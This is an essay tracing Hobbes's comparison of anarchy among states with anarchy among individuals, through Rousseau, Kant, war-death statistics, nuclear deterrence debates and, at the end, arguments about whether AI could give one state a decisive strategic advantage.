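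One part of Rousseau's theory supports the qualification he attacked. He says that a state exists only through an agreement among its members, so an enemy who could dissolve that agreement at a stroke would kill the state without killing anybody. Hobbes also thought a people could outlive its state. Rousseau blames the slaughter in actual wars partly on greed. Armies can seize land, money and men, so soldiers who set out to weaken an enemy end up as robbers.

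Rousseau's remedy was a European federation with a court and an army, a plan he had adapted from the Abbé de Saint-Pierre. He doubted that kings would ever accept it. He thought that only a revolution could establish it, and that the revolution might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent for ages. James Madison raised another objection in "Universal Peace" (*National Gazette*, 1792). The federation was to protect every member government against revolution, so it would preserve arbitrary power wherever it already existed and take away subjects' hope of better rulers.

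### Kant's duty to leave the lawless condition

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argues that neighbouring states wrong each other merely by existing side by side without law, since neither has any security against the other. Each may therefore ask the other to enter a lawful arrangement with it. Bull notes that Kant dismissed the jurists Grotius, Pufendorf and Vattel as "miserable comforters". Kant complained that statesmen constantly quoted them to justify wars, and that no state had ever given up a war because of them.

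Kant nevertheless agrees with Hobbes that lawlessness among states differs from lawlessness among individuals. He says that individuals in a lawless condition have a duty to leave it, and that others may force them to do so. He thinks this is not quite true of states, because they already have a lawful constitution inside their borders and have outgrown anyone's right to force a wider one on them. Hobbes had based the distinction instead on states' protection of work at home, which he said made them suffer less from anarchy. Kant still holds that reason condemns war absolutely and makes peace an immediate duty.

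States are to carry out this duty by forming a voluntary league. Kant thought existing states would refuse to join a single world state, so a league was the best available substitute for a world republic. He also feared that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would therefore become a "soulless despotism" (quoted in Grewal) and then fall back into anarchy. Scholars disagree about how deep these reservations went. Bull says Kant supported first a world government and then a league, whereas Grewal reads him as a consistent defender of separate republics.

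Kant expected the league to grow around a powerful republic, because republics have a reason to avoid war that monarchies lack. He argued that citizens will hesitate to vote for a war if they must fight it, pay for it and repair the damage, while a monarch can start one without giving up his banquets or his hunting.

In *Conjectures on the Beginning of Human History* (1786), Kant argues that the constant and growing preparation for war harms civilised nations more than war itself, because it uses up resources that could have gone to culture. But he also argues that the fear of war forces rulers to treat their subjects with a certain respect, since a state needs wealth to be powerful and people produce little wealth without some freedom. He thought China had lost every trace of freedom because it had no powerful enemy. His knowledge of China was poor, but his general point, that the posture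 of war protects industry by making rulers need it, is the best support any of these writers gives to Hobbes's "thereby".

### How many states have died

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the standard count of dead states in *State Death* (2007). She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, including through conquest, occupation or peaceful merger. She began with the usual scholarly list of states since 1816 and added states it omitted, many of them outside Europe. Of the 207 states on her list, 66 had died by 2000, about three quarters of them violently.

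Fifty violent deaths between 1816 and 2000 is a high number for states, which Spinoza and Clausewitz thought hard to destroy. If about seventy states existed in an average year, the period contained some 13,000 state-years, and each state's risk of violent death was roughly 0.4 per cent a year. The risk was higher up to 1945, because violent deaths became rare afterwards. This rough calculation suggests that a state before 1945 was about as likely to die violently in a given year as a person in some of the most violent societies that anthropologists have studied.

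These deaths affected the states' inhabitants very differently. In 1860 the duchies of Parma and Modena became part of what would be the kingdom of Italy, and most of their people noticed a change of flag and taxes. Fazal's evidence does not measure how many people suffered, but it counts heavily against the idea that states seldom die. She also finds that a state's death need not be final, since some states were later restored, including several that Germany occupied in the Second World War. Her main explanation for the deaths is geographical. States between two rivals were especially likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take them first.

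### What the great wars did to populations

The Thirty Years' War ended in 1648, three years before *Leviathan* appeared. It began as a revolt inside the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German territories under an elected emperor, and drew in Denmark, Sweden, France and Spain. Nobody counted the dead at the time. In 1940 the historian Günther Franz combined local studies of tax lists, parish registers and abandoned houses, and concluded that the countryside had lost about 40 per cent of its people and the towns about a third. Critics replied that officials had exaggerated their losses to get tax relief and that many of the missing had only moved away. One critic, S. H. Steinberg, doubted that the population had fallen at all. Peter Wilson, in *Europe's Tragedy* (2009), estimates that it fell by 15 to 20 per cent.

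Disease and hunger killed far more people than weapons did. Armies carried plague from town to town and took the grain and animals that villages needed for the next year's crop. Franz found losses of more than half in a band running from Pomerania in the north-east to Württemberg in the south-west, while Hamburg and much of the north-west had light losses. In the worst districts people stopped sowing because soldiers would eat the harvest, a result that Hobbes said hostility between sovereigns would not produce.

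A defender of Hobbes could call this a civil war, since the German princes owed allegiance to the emperor. But the princes also kept armies and made treaties, and for much of the war the largest foreign armies belonged to kings who owed him no allegiance. Limiting the qualification to wars in which no one disputes who is sovereign would exclude most of the wars that Hobbes's contemporaries feared.

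Vaughan, writing in the third year of the First World War, thought the wars since Napoleon had been the most murderous ever. He blamed the concentration of power in half a dozen governments, modern weapons and conscription. He was a British patriot and put most of the guilt on Germany, but later counts support his sense of the scale of the killing. The First World War killed roughly 9 or 10 million soldiers and at least 6 million civilians, about one in every hundred people then alive. Most estimates of deaths in the Second World War are between 60 and 80 million, or around 3 per cent of the world's population.

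The Soviet Union's loss, the largest of any country, shows how demographers estimate war deaths. The country had about 197 million people in June 1941. Russian demographers estimated how many of them were still alive at the end of 1945. They subtracted the deaths expected in peacetime from the number who had died, then added the extra deaths of children born during the war. The result was 26.6 million, more than 13 per cent of the population. This total is fairly reliable, but the method cannot separate deaths in battle from deaths from hunger, disease or massacre, or deaths under German occupation from deaths in Soviet camps.

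Poland is a harder case for Hobbes. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered it in five weeks in 1939. Between 5.5 and 6 million of its 35 million people died, about half of them Jews, and the great majority died after the conquest. Hobbes's remedy for a defeated people, submission to the victor, failed because the German government wanted much of the land without its inhabitants, and it murdered Jews who had obeyed every order. The Polish state returned in 1945, as Clausewitz might have predicted, but about a sixth of the people it had governed were dead. The invulnerability thesis does not account for these deaths either.

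### Violent death without a state

These losses are evidence against Hobbes only if life without a sovereign is less deadly. In *War Before Civilization* (1996), the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley gathered evidence from skeletons with embedded arrowheads or crushed skulls, and from anthropologists' records of how people died in stateless societies. He estimated that war killed about 0.5 per cent of a typical stateless society's population each year. He calculated that war at that rate would have killed about 2 billion people in the twentieth century.

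Azar Gat reached a similar result in *War in Human Civilization* (2006). He relied heavily on Aboriginal Australia, where hunter-gatherers had lived without farmers or states nearby until 1788, and estimated that perhaps 15 per cent of adults, and a quarter of men, died by violence. He concluded that Hobbes was much closer to the truth than Rousseau. Steven Pinker made these figures famous in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He found an average of 524 war deaths a year per 100,000 people across 27 stateless societies, and put the figure for the whole world in the twentieth century at about 60, even after including deaths from genocides and famines that governments caused.

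Dividing each loss by the number of years it took puts the cases on one scale, although the figures do not all measure the same thing.

| Population | Loss per year | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 27 stateless societies (Pinker) | 0.5% | Deaths in warfare |
| Holy Roman Empire, 1618–1648 (Wilson) | 0.5–0.7% | Net fall in population, including disease and emigration |
| Poland, 1939–1945 | about 3% | Deaths from war, occupation and genocide |
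| Soviet Union, 1941–1945 | about 3.4% | All deaths above the peacetime number |
| World, twentieth century (Pinker) | 0.06% | Deaths from war, genocide and man-made famine |

Averaged over a century and the whole world, people who lived under states were eight or nine times safer than those in Pinker's stateless societies, but people in the Soviet Union between 1941 and 1945 were in six or seven times more danger than those societies. Even Poland's dead, averaged over the whole twentieth century, come to about 0.2 per cent a year, less than half of Keeley's estimate. Rousseau was right that national wars are far more terrible than private ones, if he meant a single war while it lasts. Over a lifetime, though, national wars killed a smaller share of people, because most people under most states went for decades without one.

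Pinker's comparison has serious critics, including the anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson. He examined the archaeological sites that Pinker used as part of his evidence and found that one was listed twice and that some had only a single violent death. He argued that the list consisted of unusually violent cases and could not represent prehistory in general. He has also argued that contact with colonial powers worsened many of the tribal wars that anthropologists recorded, because it brought new weapons, diseases and goods to fight over. If so, states caused part of the violence that Keeley and Pinker attribute to statelessness.

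Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 societies of nomadic hunter-gatherers. In more than half of the killings, one person killed one other, often in a personal quarrel. Nearly half of the societies had no record of a killing by more than one attacker. Fry and Söderberg concluded that nomadic hunter-gatherers commit murder but seldom wage war. This is a good argument against the view that war is as old as mankind, but Hobbes's argument doesn't depend on that view, because a man who fears being murdered by his neighbour has the same reason to want a ruler as one who fears a raid.

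Another objection concerns size. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt (2017) found that the share of people who die in war falls as populations grow, both in stateless societies and in the countries that fought the world wars. A raid that kills five people kills a tenth of a band of fifty but a tiny share of a nation of fifty million. Falk and Hildebolt infer that small societies are no more violent by nature than large ones. Their finding fits Hobbes's view that people are safer in a large group under one ruler. Their inference may well be right too, but it doesn't contradict Hobbes, who never claimed that states make people gentler. Gat also explains part of the difference by size, since a large state sends a smaller share of its men to fight and most of its people live far from the frontier.

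None of these studies compares exactly what Hobbes compared. He imagined individuals with no one over them, but the stateless people in the studies lived in families and bands with customs, trade and elders. They also had arts and a kind of society, which Hobbes said were impossible in the state of nature. Much of the killing was between groups, and in that respect was more like war between small states than a war of every man against every man. The misery Hobbes described may never have existed in the form he gave it, so he probably overstated the difference between individuals and sovereigns.

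Death rates also leave out industry, which Hobbes's qualification specifically mentions. The record on industry is more favorable to his claim. Britain was at war for about half of the years between 1689 and 1815, and in the same period its trade grew enormously and its industrial revolution began. Few of those wars reached British soil. An island with a strong navy could remain constantly ready for war while its economy flourished, much as Hobbes said. Württemberg in the 1630s was just as much a part of Europe's anarchy, but it had no sea or navy to protect it.

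### What an average hides

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, counted the deaths from what he called deadly quarrels, from murders to world wars, between about 1820 and 1950. His list, published posthumously as *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (1960), contains 315 wars. The two world wars caused about three fifths of all the deaths. Murders and other tiny quarrels caused the next largest share, and the other 313 wars together caused less than a quarter.

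A single war can change the average death toll substantially, whereas measuring one more person hardly changes the average height. In many data sets, the chance that a war kills more than *x* people falls roughly in proportion to *x*<sup>−α</sup>. Aaron Clauset (2018) studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that α was about one half for battle deaths. With that value, wars that kill a hundred times as many people are only a tenth as common, so they add ten times as much to the total. This pattern continues as wars get larger, until the world's population sets a limit.

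An average taken over a period without a very large war will therefore usually be too low. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) analysed two thousand years of wars, allowing for errors in the old reports, and calculated that the true average number of deaths in a war is considerably higher than the average in the wars recorded so far. A statistician in 1913 could have compared Keeley's stateless societies with Europe since Waterloo, nearly a century earlier, and found Hobbes's qualification almost beyond dispute, because the two world wars, which did most to weaken the case for it, had not yet happened.

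## Whether nuclear weapons ended the difference, 1945–2013

On 6 August 1945 one American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima, and about 140,000 people were dead by the end of the year. Bombers had been reaching cities behind the front for years, but it usually took hundreds of them to ruin a city, and the defenders could inflict heavy losses on each raid. Defenders who shot down nine in ten aircraft carrying atomic bombs could still lose the city, so an enemy could now destroy a people's industry without capturing any forts.

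Physicists and political thinkers soon concluded that states could no longer protect their people, and that the weapons, or sovereignty itself, therefore had to pass to a higher authority. Deudney (2024) calls this view nuclear one-worldism in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*. It amounts to the first argument that a technology had removed the difference Hobbes saw between anarchy among sovereigns and anarchy among individuals, though its supporters may not have had Hobbes in mind.

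### The broken shell

In a passage that Rolf quotes from the 1946 collection *One World or None*, Albert Einstein says people can feel safe only if an organisation above the states prevents them from making war and alone controls the military power needed to stop them.

Hans Morgenthau was a less likely convert, because he led the realist school, which sees world politics as a struggle for power among states. By 1960 he was arguing that no state could protect its citizens against an all-out atomic attack, and that governments should therefore make themselves "superfluous as the guardians of their respective territorial frontiers" and hand their nuclear weapons to an agency with worldwide power. He thought a nuclear war would kill whole societies, destroy everything they had built and reduce the survivors to barbarism. Hobbes's list of what people lose in the state of nature, which includes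 buildings, arts and letters, describes nearly the same losses.

Grewal thinks Morgenthau was only taking a borrowed version of Hobbes to its logical conclusion, since Hobbes never proposed a world ruler. Morgenthau did not expect to see one. According to Deudney, Morgenthau thought a world state was necessary but impossible until people felt they belonged to the world as they now feel they belong to nations.

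John Herz's "Rise and Demise of the Territorial State" (1957) explained why the bomb threatened the state in particular. Herz argued that people come to accept the authority of whatever unit can protect them, much as Hobbes had made obedience depend on protection. In the Middle Ages this unit was the castle or the walled town. Gunpowder broke the walls, so rulers moved their defences outward to fortresses along the frontier, and the large territorial state became the protecting unit. Herz called its defences a hard shell. Blockades, propaganda and bombers had already weakened the shell by 1945, and nuclear weapons made it useless. By this reasoning the territorial state should give way, as the castle had.

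Rolf notes that several of these writers were German Jews who had experienced Nazi terror and feared another aggressor, this time with nuclear weapons. They had good reason to doubt that every ruler would be cautious.

They and their allies disagreed about what should replace the separate states. Deudney describes a committee in Chicago that drafted a constitution for a democratic world federation, and others who wanted a world state whose only power was a monopoly on nuclear weapons. James Burnham, an American writer, wanted the United States to destroy the Soviet Union quickly and form a world government itself. All of them saw that a world government might become a tyranny with nobody outside it to help its victims. They proposed many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rely on.

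### Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought a world authority might come about without everyone's free consent. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and Russell suggested several times that it use this monopoly to make the Soviet Union give up developing its own.

In *Russell's leviathan*, Lippincott traces how the suggestion hardened. In a letter of September 1945, Russell said that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it. Later that month he wrote in a newspaper that a more imperialistic America could insist on disarming every country outside its alliance, and that any wars this required would be brief. By December 1947 he was proposing an alliance strong enough to invite the Soviet Union to join and threaten war if the Soviets refused. He expected the Soviet leaders to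 give in.

He also considered what would happen if they did not. At first he thought bombing a few Soviet cities would be enough. Later he estimated that the war might kill 500 million people, about a fifth of everyone then alive, and set European civilisation back by five centuries, but he still thought it worth fighting. He was threatening a preventive attack, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later.

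Russell did not mention Hobbes in these statements, but Lippincott finds Hobbes's reasoning in them. In *Power* (1938), Russell called despotism the natural first step after anarchy and said that the despotism of one nation would probably have to end war. In *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), he wrote that whatever is valid in Hobbes's case for government is also valid for international government. Trainer likewise observes in *Solitary, Poor, Nasty, Brutish and Short* that Russell wanted countries to adopt among themselves the politics Hobbes wanted within them. In Hobbes's terms, Russell proposed worldwide sovereignty by acquisition, with the United States offering other nations their lives in return for submission. Russell was more hopeful than Hobbes about the result. He believed that war did more than anything else to produce dictators, and that rulers would therefore gradually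 become milder in a world without war.

Lippincott identifies the worst flaw in Russell's plan, which is that it risked creating the state of nature it was meant to escape. Hobbes could use the state of nature as a frightening picture to persuade people to accept a ruler, but a nuclear war might really leave its survivors without government or science. Russell also overrated the American nuclear monopoly. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty a year later, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

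Russell later denied having advocated such a war. In a 1959 BBC interview he came closer to admitting it, saying he had hoped the Russians would give way, but "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

### The failed bargain of 1946

A U.S. State Department report of early 1946, which Craig describes in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, proposed that a United Nations agency inspect atomic work everywhere and gradually take over American materials and knowledge. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors, most of them from the West, while the United States still had its bombs.

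The Americans also feared for their own safety. They had just learnt how much Soviet spies knew about their atomic programme, and if the Soviet Union secretly built a bomb after they had given theirs up, they would be at its mercy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not enough. In June President Truman's envoy, Bernard Baruch, presented a stricter plan, under which the United States would hand over nothing until inspection was complete, and no country could veto action against a violator. The Soviet Union abstained from the final vote, and the plan failed.

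Hobbes described this problem in chapter 14 of *Leviathan*. Where no power can enforce an agreement, he says, whoever carries out his part first "does but betray himself to his enemy". Craig concludes that nuclear states will disarm only under an authority strong enough to guarantee that all the others have disarmed too, and that they will reject this authority if one of them controls it. In 1946 only the United States could have staffed and run such an authority.

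### Whether the bomb made states equal

Like Bull, the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier thought inequality explained why states had managed without a common ruler. *Continuity of Political Philosophy* quotes his book *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), where he says their condition is tolerable "because it lacks the fundamental equality Hobbes finds in the state of nature". Howard Warrender had similarly written in *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes* (1957) that states of unequal power and vulnerability could get what they needed from treaties and alliances, and so did not need to give up their sovereignty.

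If anarchy among states was tolerable because they were unequal, a weapon that made them equal would make it intolerable. Gauthier believed nuclear weapons were having this effect. As they spread, a small state could destroy a large one, much as Hobbes's weakest man can kill the strongest. Gauthier considered states equal in this sense even though some had far more warheads than others, because all could suffer a nuclear attack.

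This was true of the United States and the Soviet Union, but not of most other pairs of states. By 2013 nine states had nuclear weapons and more than 180 did not. Belgium could no more destroy Russia than it could have destroyed Germany in 1914. Bull wrote in 1981 that the spread of nuclear weapons had not so far made states equally vulnerable, and that the world might never reach the point where every state could destroy every other.

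Gregory Kavka, an American philosopher who wrote extensively on Hobbes, gave the wider argument its name in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). Several writers had claimed that Hobbes's case for a sovereign over individuals also requires a world government once states have nuclear weapons, and Kavka calls this the Nuclear World Government Argument. Its supporters put it in different ways, but a version that followed Hobbes closely would have these steps:

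1. Nuclear-armed states have no common power over them.
2. Each can destroy the others, and none can defend itself against such an attack.
3. Each therefore has reason to distrust the others and to strike before they do.
4. The resulting war would be as bad for their people as the state of nature is for individuals.
5. Only a common power can remove the danger.
6. States therefore have good reason to set one up.

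States plainly have no common power over them, and few people doubted that an all-out nuclear war would be at least as miserable as anything Hobbes described. The claim that each state has reason to strike first is the weak point, because being able to destroy an enemy does not by itself make an attack sensible. Even if all the other steps are true, the conclusion is open to doubt, because a world government might become a tyranny or break up in a civil war fought with the weapons it had collected.

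Hobbes's case also rests on prosperity, and nuclear weapons affect only the part about safety. States already had farms, courts and markets, and their people could prosper as long as no war came. World output per person more than doubled between 1950 and 1990, while the two superpowers aimed tens of thousands of warheads at each other. States still upheld what Hobbes called "the industry of their subjects", though a nuclear war could have ended it.

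### Hitting back

Marshall Cohen, an American philosopher whom Rolf quotes, accepts that nuclear weapons make states more like Hobbes's individuals, since they let nations destroy one another's populations. But he thinks the comparison is undermined because nuclear states, unlike Hobbes's men or people fighting a duel with guns, "can respond in kind after they have been hit".

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Owning bombs does not guarantee it. In the 1950s most American bombers were based at a few airfields, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that a surprise attack might destroy them on the ground. Both superpowers later buried missiles in concrete silos and put others on submarines, which an enemy could not find all at once. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 per cent of a country's 1,000 warheads, the remaining fifty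 would be enough to ruin fifty cities.

If both sides have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, Hobbes's reason for striking first disappears, because the attacker will be destroyed as well. Each side does best by waiting as long as it expects the other to wait. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better by attacking whatever the other did.

By the end of his time as American defence secretary in the 1960s, Robert McNamara wanted forces that could absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Unlike Hobbes's forts, these forces could not block an attack, but they could deter one. In this sense the "thereby" in Hobbes's qualification was true again, although the protection now depended entirely on the enemy choosing not to attack.

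Bull went further and reported a widespread view that deterrence had made anarchy "not less but more tolerable than it was before". Fear of death drives Hobbes's individuals out of the state of nature, but it had kept the nuclear powers in his "posture of gladiators", armed and watching one another. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz welcomed the gradual spread of nuclear weapons because he thought states that had them would be too frightened to fight one another. Herz also changed his mind, conceding in "The Territorial State Revisited" (1968) that the state had not become obsolete as the castle had, partly because nuclear weapons were too destructive to use.

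"More tolerable" is too generous for the world as a whole. The superpowers avoided fighting each other directly, but they supplied weapons to wars elsewhere and fought in some of them, and the Korean War alone killed more than two million people. Korea and Vietnam suffered much of the harm from a rivalry that Americans and Russians survived fairly comfortably. Bull's description was accurate for the nuclear powers when he wrote it and still was in 2013.

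### Whether deterrence can last

Craig thinks the long success of deterrence proves little. In a 2003 book that Rolf quotes, he calls the prediction that deterrence will never fail "a utopian and ahistorical kind of thinking". When deterrence does fail, he expects the war to kill hundreds of millions of people, and possibly everyone. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), he says this danger gets less news coverage than other global problems but matters more to many supporters of a world state.

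If the chance of nuclear war is a constant *p* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63 per cent, and over a long enough period war becomes almost certain. There were 64 years without nuclear war between 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, and 2013. The chance of this would have been under 4 per cent if the risk had been 5 per cent a year, but slightly better than even if it had been 1 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against a very high risk, but it hardly helps to tell a moderate risk from a tiny one.

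Craig's conclusion does not follow if the risk keeps falling. If the risk started at 1 per cent a year and halved every ten years, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 14 per cent. Supporters of arms control can reasonably aim for such a decline. Yet Deudney describes the opposite trend since about 2000, as the United States left several treaties, relations with Russia worsened, and more countries acquired nuclear weapons or enlarged their arsenals.

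He also argues that historians now know the danger was greater than people thought during the Cold War. They have learnt the most about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Soviet Union secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba. American leaders did not know that Soviet troops on the island also had dozens of smaller nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. On 27 October the US Navy dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A member of the crew said that the captain, unable to reach Moscow, ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and that another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down.

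Accidents and false alarms came close to causing disaster even when there was no crisis. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence as it fell, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported the warning as a false alarm.

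Deudney cites scholars who credit the outcome in 1962 to "dumb luck". Each time, however, somebody stopped to think, possibly because he feared retaliation. Nobody can tell from these cases how often such people would fail, because every crisis available for study ended without a nuclear war. The cases do show that deterrence relied on rulers weighing costs and benefits, but also on single switches and on individual officers such as Arkhipov and Petrov, who could have been asleep or on leave.

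Craig and Deudney both want to change the political order. Craig favours a world state that owns all nuclear weapons. He admits that trying to build one might provoke the war it is meant to prevent, since present stability rests partly on the weapons that states would have to surrender. Deudney would instead have states dismantle their weapons, keep the means of rebuilding them at well-defended sites, and let one another monitor those sites. A government could still retaliate eventually, but it would need much longer to start a nuclear war. Craig replies that such a system would amount to an American peace, and that countries such as Russia and China would reject it for the reasons Stalin rejected the plans of 1946.

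### Attackers who cannot be deterred

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people feared an enemy who did not care about retaliation. Rolf thinks deterrence fails against terrorists who are willing to die and have no territory to bomb. He compares the danger they pose to the secret plots in Hobbes's state of nature. A great power that is safe from a hostile alliance may still be vulnerable to a bomb that a state has secretly passed to terrorists.

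Rolf gives evidence that the danger was real. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden met Pakistani nuclear scientists and asked for help building a weapon. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, ran a smuggling network for nuclear equipment. North Korea has no religious tie to Islamist groups, but it is poor and might sell to them.

A state that gave terrorists a nuclear weapon would still have to fear retaliation if the victim could trace the weapon back to it. The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt doubted that such a transfer could stay secret. Stephen Rosen replied that tracing a weapon would become harder as more states acquired them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2013) found that investigators had identified the group responsible for 36 of the 37 terrorist attacks that had killed at least ten people in the United States or a major allied country.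 They also found that few terrorist groups have state sponsors, and that those that do usually have only one, so a victim would have a short list of suspects. None of those attacks was nuclear, but the findings suggest that deliberately giving terrorists a weapon would be very risky for any government that wants to survive. They are less reassuring about theft, or about an official who acts without his government's knowledge.

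A single bomb would also fall far short of making terrorists and states equal in Hobbes's sense. It could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city, but a country of 300 million would still have its farms, government and army, while a man stabbed in his sleep has nothing comparable left. To bring about the misery Hobbes had in mind, terrorists would need many bombs or would have to trick two nuclear states into attacking each other.

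Rolf himself doubts that this threat will lead states to accept a common ruler. He attributes much of the fear after 2001 to the media and to politicians who presented terrorism as a threat to national survival. The strongest states, which need such a ruler least, can guard nuclear material and share intelligence about smugglers without handing their weapons to anyone.

### Why vulnerability was not enough

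Einstein and Herz were right that states could no longer keep destruction out, but they were too quick to infer that states had become like individuals. A man in the state of nature is vulnerable, and he also has no second chance, little warning, and neighbours who may profit from his death. Nuclear states were as vulnerable as he is but differed from him in the other three respects.

Nuclear weapons that could survive a first attack let a state retaliate, and also gave its leaders time. A government that knows its submarines would survive can wait to find out whether a warning is false. If it expects to lose its weapons in the first attack, it has to decide before the missiles land, which may be only about half an hour after they are launched from another continent. In 1962 President Kennedy had longer than that because American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles in Cuba before they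 were all ready to fire. On the first day, most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. After several days of argument he chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down.

Neither government could have gained much by destroying the other. In the state of nature, a robber who kills a farmer gets the crop, but a superpower that burned its rival's cities would have had little left to take and might have starved its own people. In the 1980s atmospheric scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause crop failures far away, an effect known as nuclear winter. Deudney concludes that a large nuclear attack would be suicidal even if the victim never fired back. Scientists have disagreed about how severe the cooling would be, but any serious loss of harvests would also harm the attacker.

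Hitler's Germany had wanted much of Poland's land without its people, and the early one-worlders feared a ruler like Hitler with nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers of the Cold War had cruel rulers too, including Stalin and Mao, but these men wanted their own states to survive. Nuclear weapons made it far easier to kill a population, but governments still needed millions of their own people as workers and soldiers.

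Of these safeguards, the ability to retaliate depends most directly on technology. Some writers expect AI to make it possible for one side to find and destroy the other's submarines and silos. A side that could be disarmed this way would lose its ability to retaliate and would have much less time to think.

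## Whether AI could let one state win outright, 2014–2026

Hobbes expected rulers to attack when they saw a clear advantage, but he never described an advantage large enough to defeat every other state. The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom meant a lead big enough for "complete world domination", as Mateusz notes in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis.

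Bostrom thought the outcome would depend on how far the leading project is ahead of its nearest rival and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Leaders in past technology races were typically a few months to a few years ahead. If AI makes this transition in days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins, but if it takes decades, others will have time to catch up.

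Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into an argument about American policy in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He argues that whoever has superintelligence will completely dominate those who do not, so the United States and its allies must get it first. Mateusz credits the series and an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, with making the case for racing prominent in 2024. Later that year, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) treats this "dominance doctrine" as one of the main schools of expert opinion. The other two are that people will lose control of AI, and that AI will take over much human work without upsetting the balance of power.

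Aschenbrenner argues that AI will speed up AI research, which will turn a small lead into a large one. The leading state would then use its better AI to build weapons that disarm its nuclear rivals, or its economy would outgrow theirs. Any of these steps could fail even if the earlier ones succeeded.

### How a small lead might widen

Progress in AI now depends partly on how fast human researchers work. If AI systems did most of the research, it would depend on how good those systems were, and each generation could help build a better one. AI might also ease shortages of computing power by designing better chips. Amadori and colleagues report the doctrine's conclusion that the gap between the leader and everyone else could then only grow.

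The leading state's AI pulls further ahead in relative terms only if better AI raises the rate of improvement itself. If two states improve at the same exponential rate *g*, and one is *τ* months behind, the leader's AI is always e<sup>*gτ*</sup> times as capable as the follower's. If the rate rises as AI improves, a follower that goes through the same stages later will still be *τ* months behind, but the ratio will grow because each of those months will contain more progress.

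*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages of this acceleration are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering. But it also cites analysts who expect spying to make any lead short-lived. Aschenbrenner likewise warned that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their key methods, or even a finished model, and use them to start its own rapid improvement.

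### Seven months ahead

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI into one index, found that American developers had built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as almost closed. Both findings can be true, since models built a few months apart may score similarly on many tests.

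The latest reports differ on how closely Chinese models are following American ones. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that a new Chinese model had matched an earlier American one within 93 days. It was still 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models on a separate index.

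Other countries can follow quickly too, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with enough chips can then run those models. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average only four months behind the closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 that July, as Michael Froman notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

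How much a seven-month lead matters depends on how fast military technology advances. Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, at least ten times the usual speed. At ten times, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, the low end of the coalition's lead over Iraq, but a seven-month lead equals less than six. For seven months to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance about 34 times as fast as usual.

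Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improved itself fast enough, and this calculation cannot rule that out. It shows how much AI progress would have to accelerate for the gap Epoch AI has measured to be decisive. That measurement covers only models that outsiders can test, and either country may have better unreleased ones.

### From better models to better weapons

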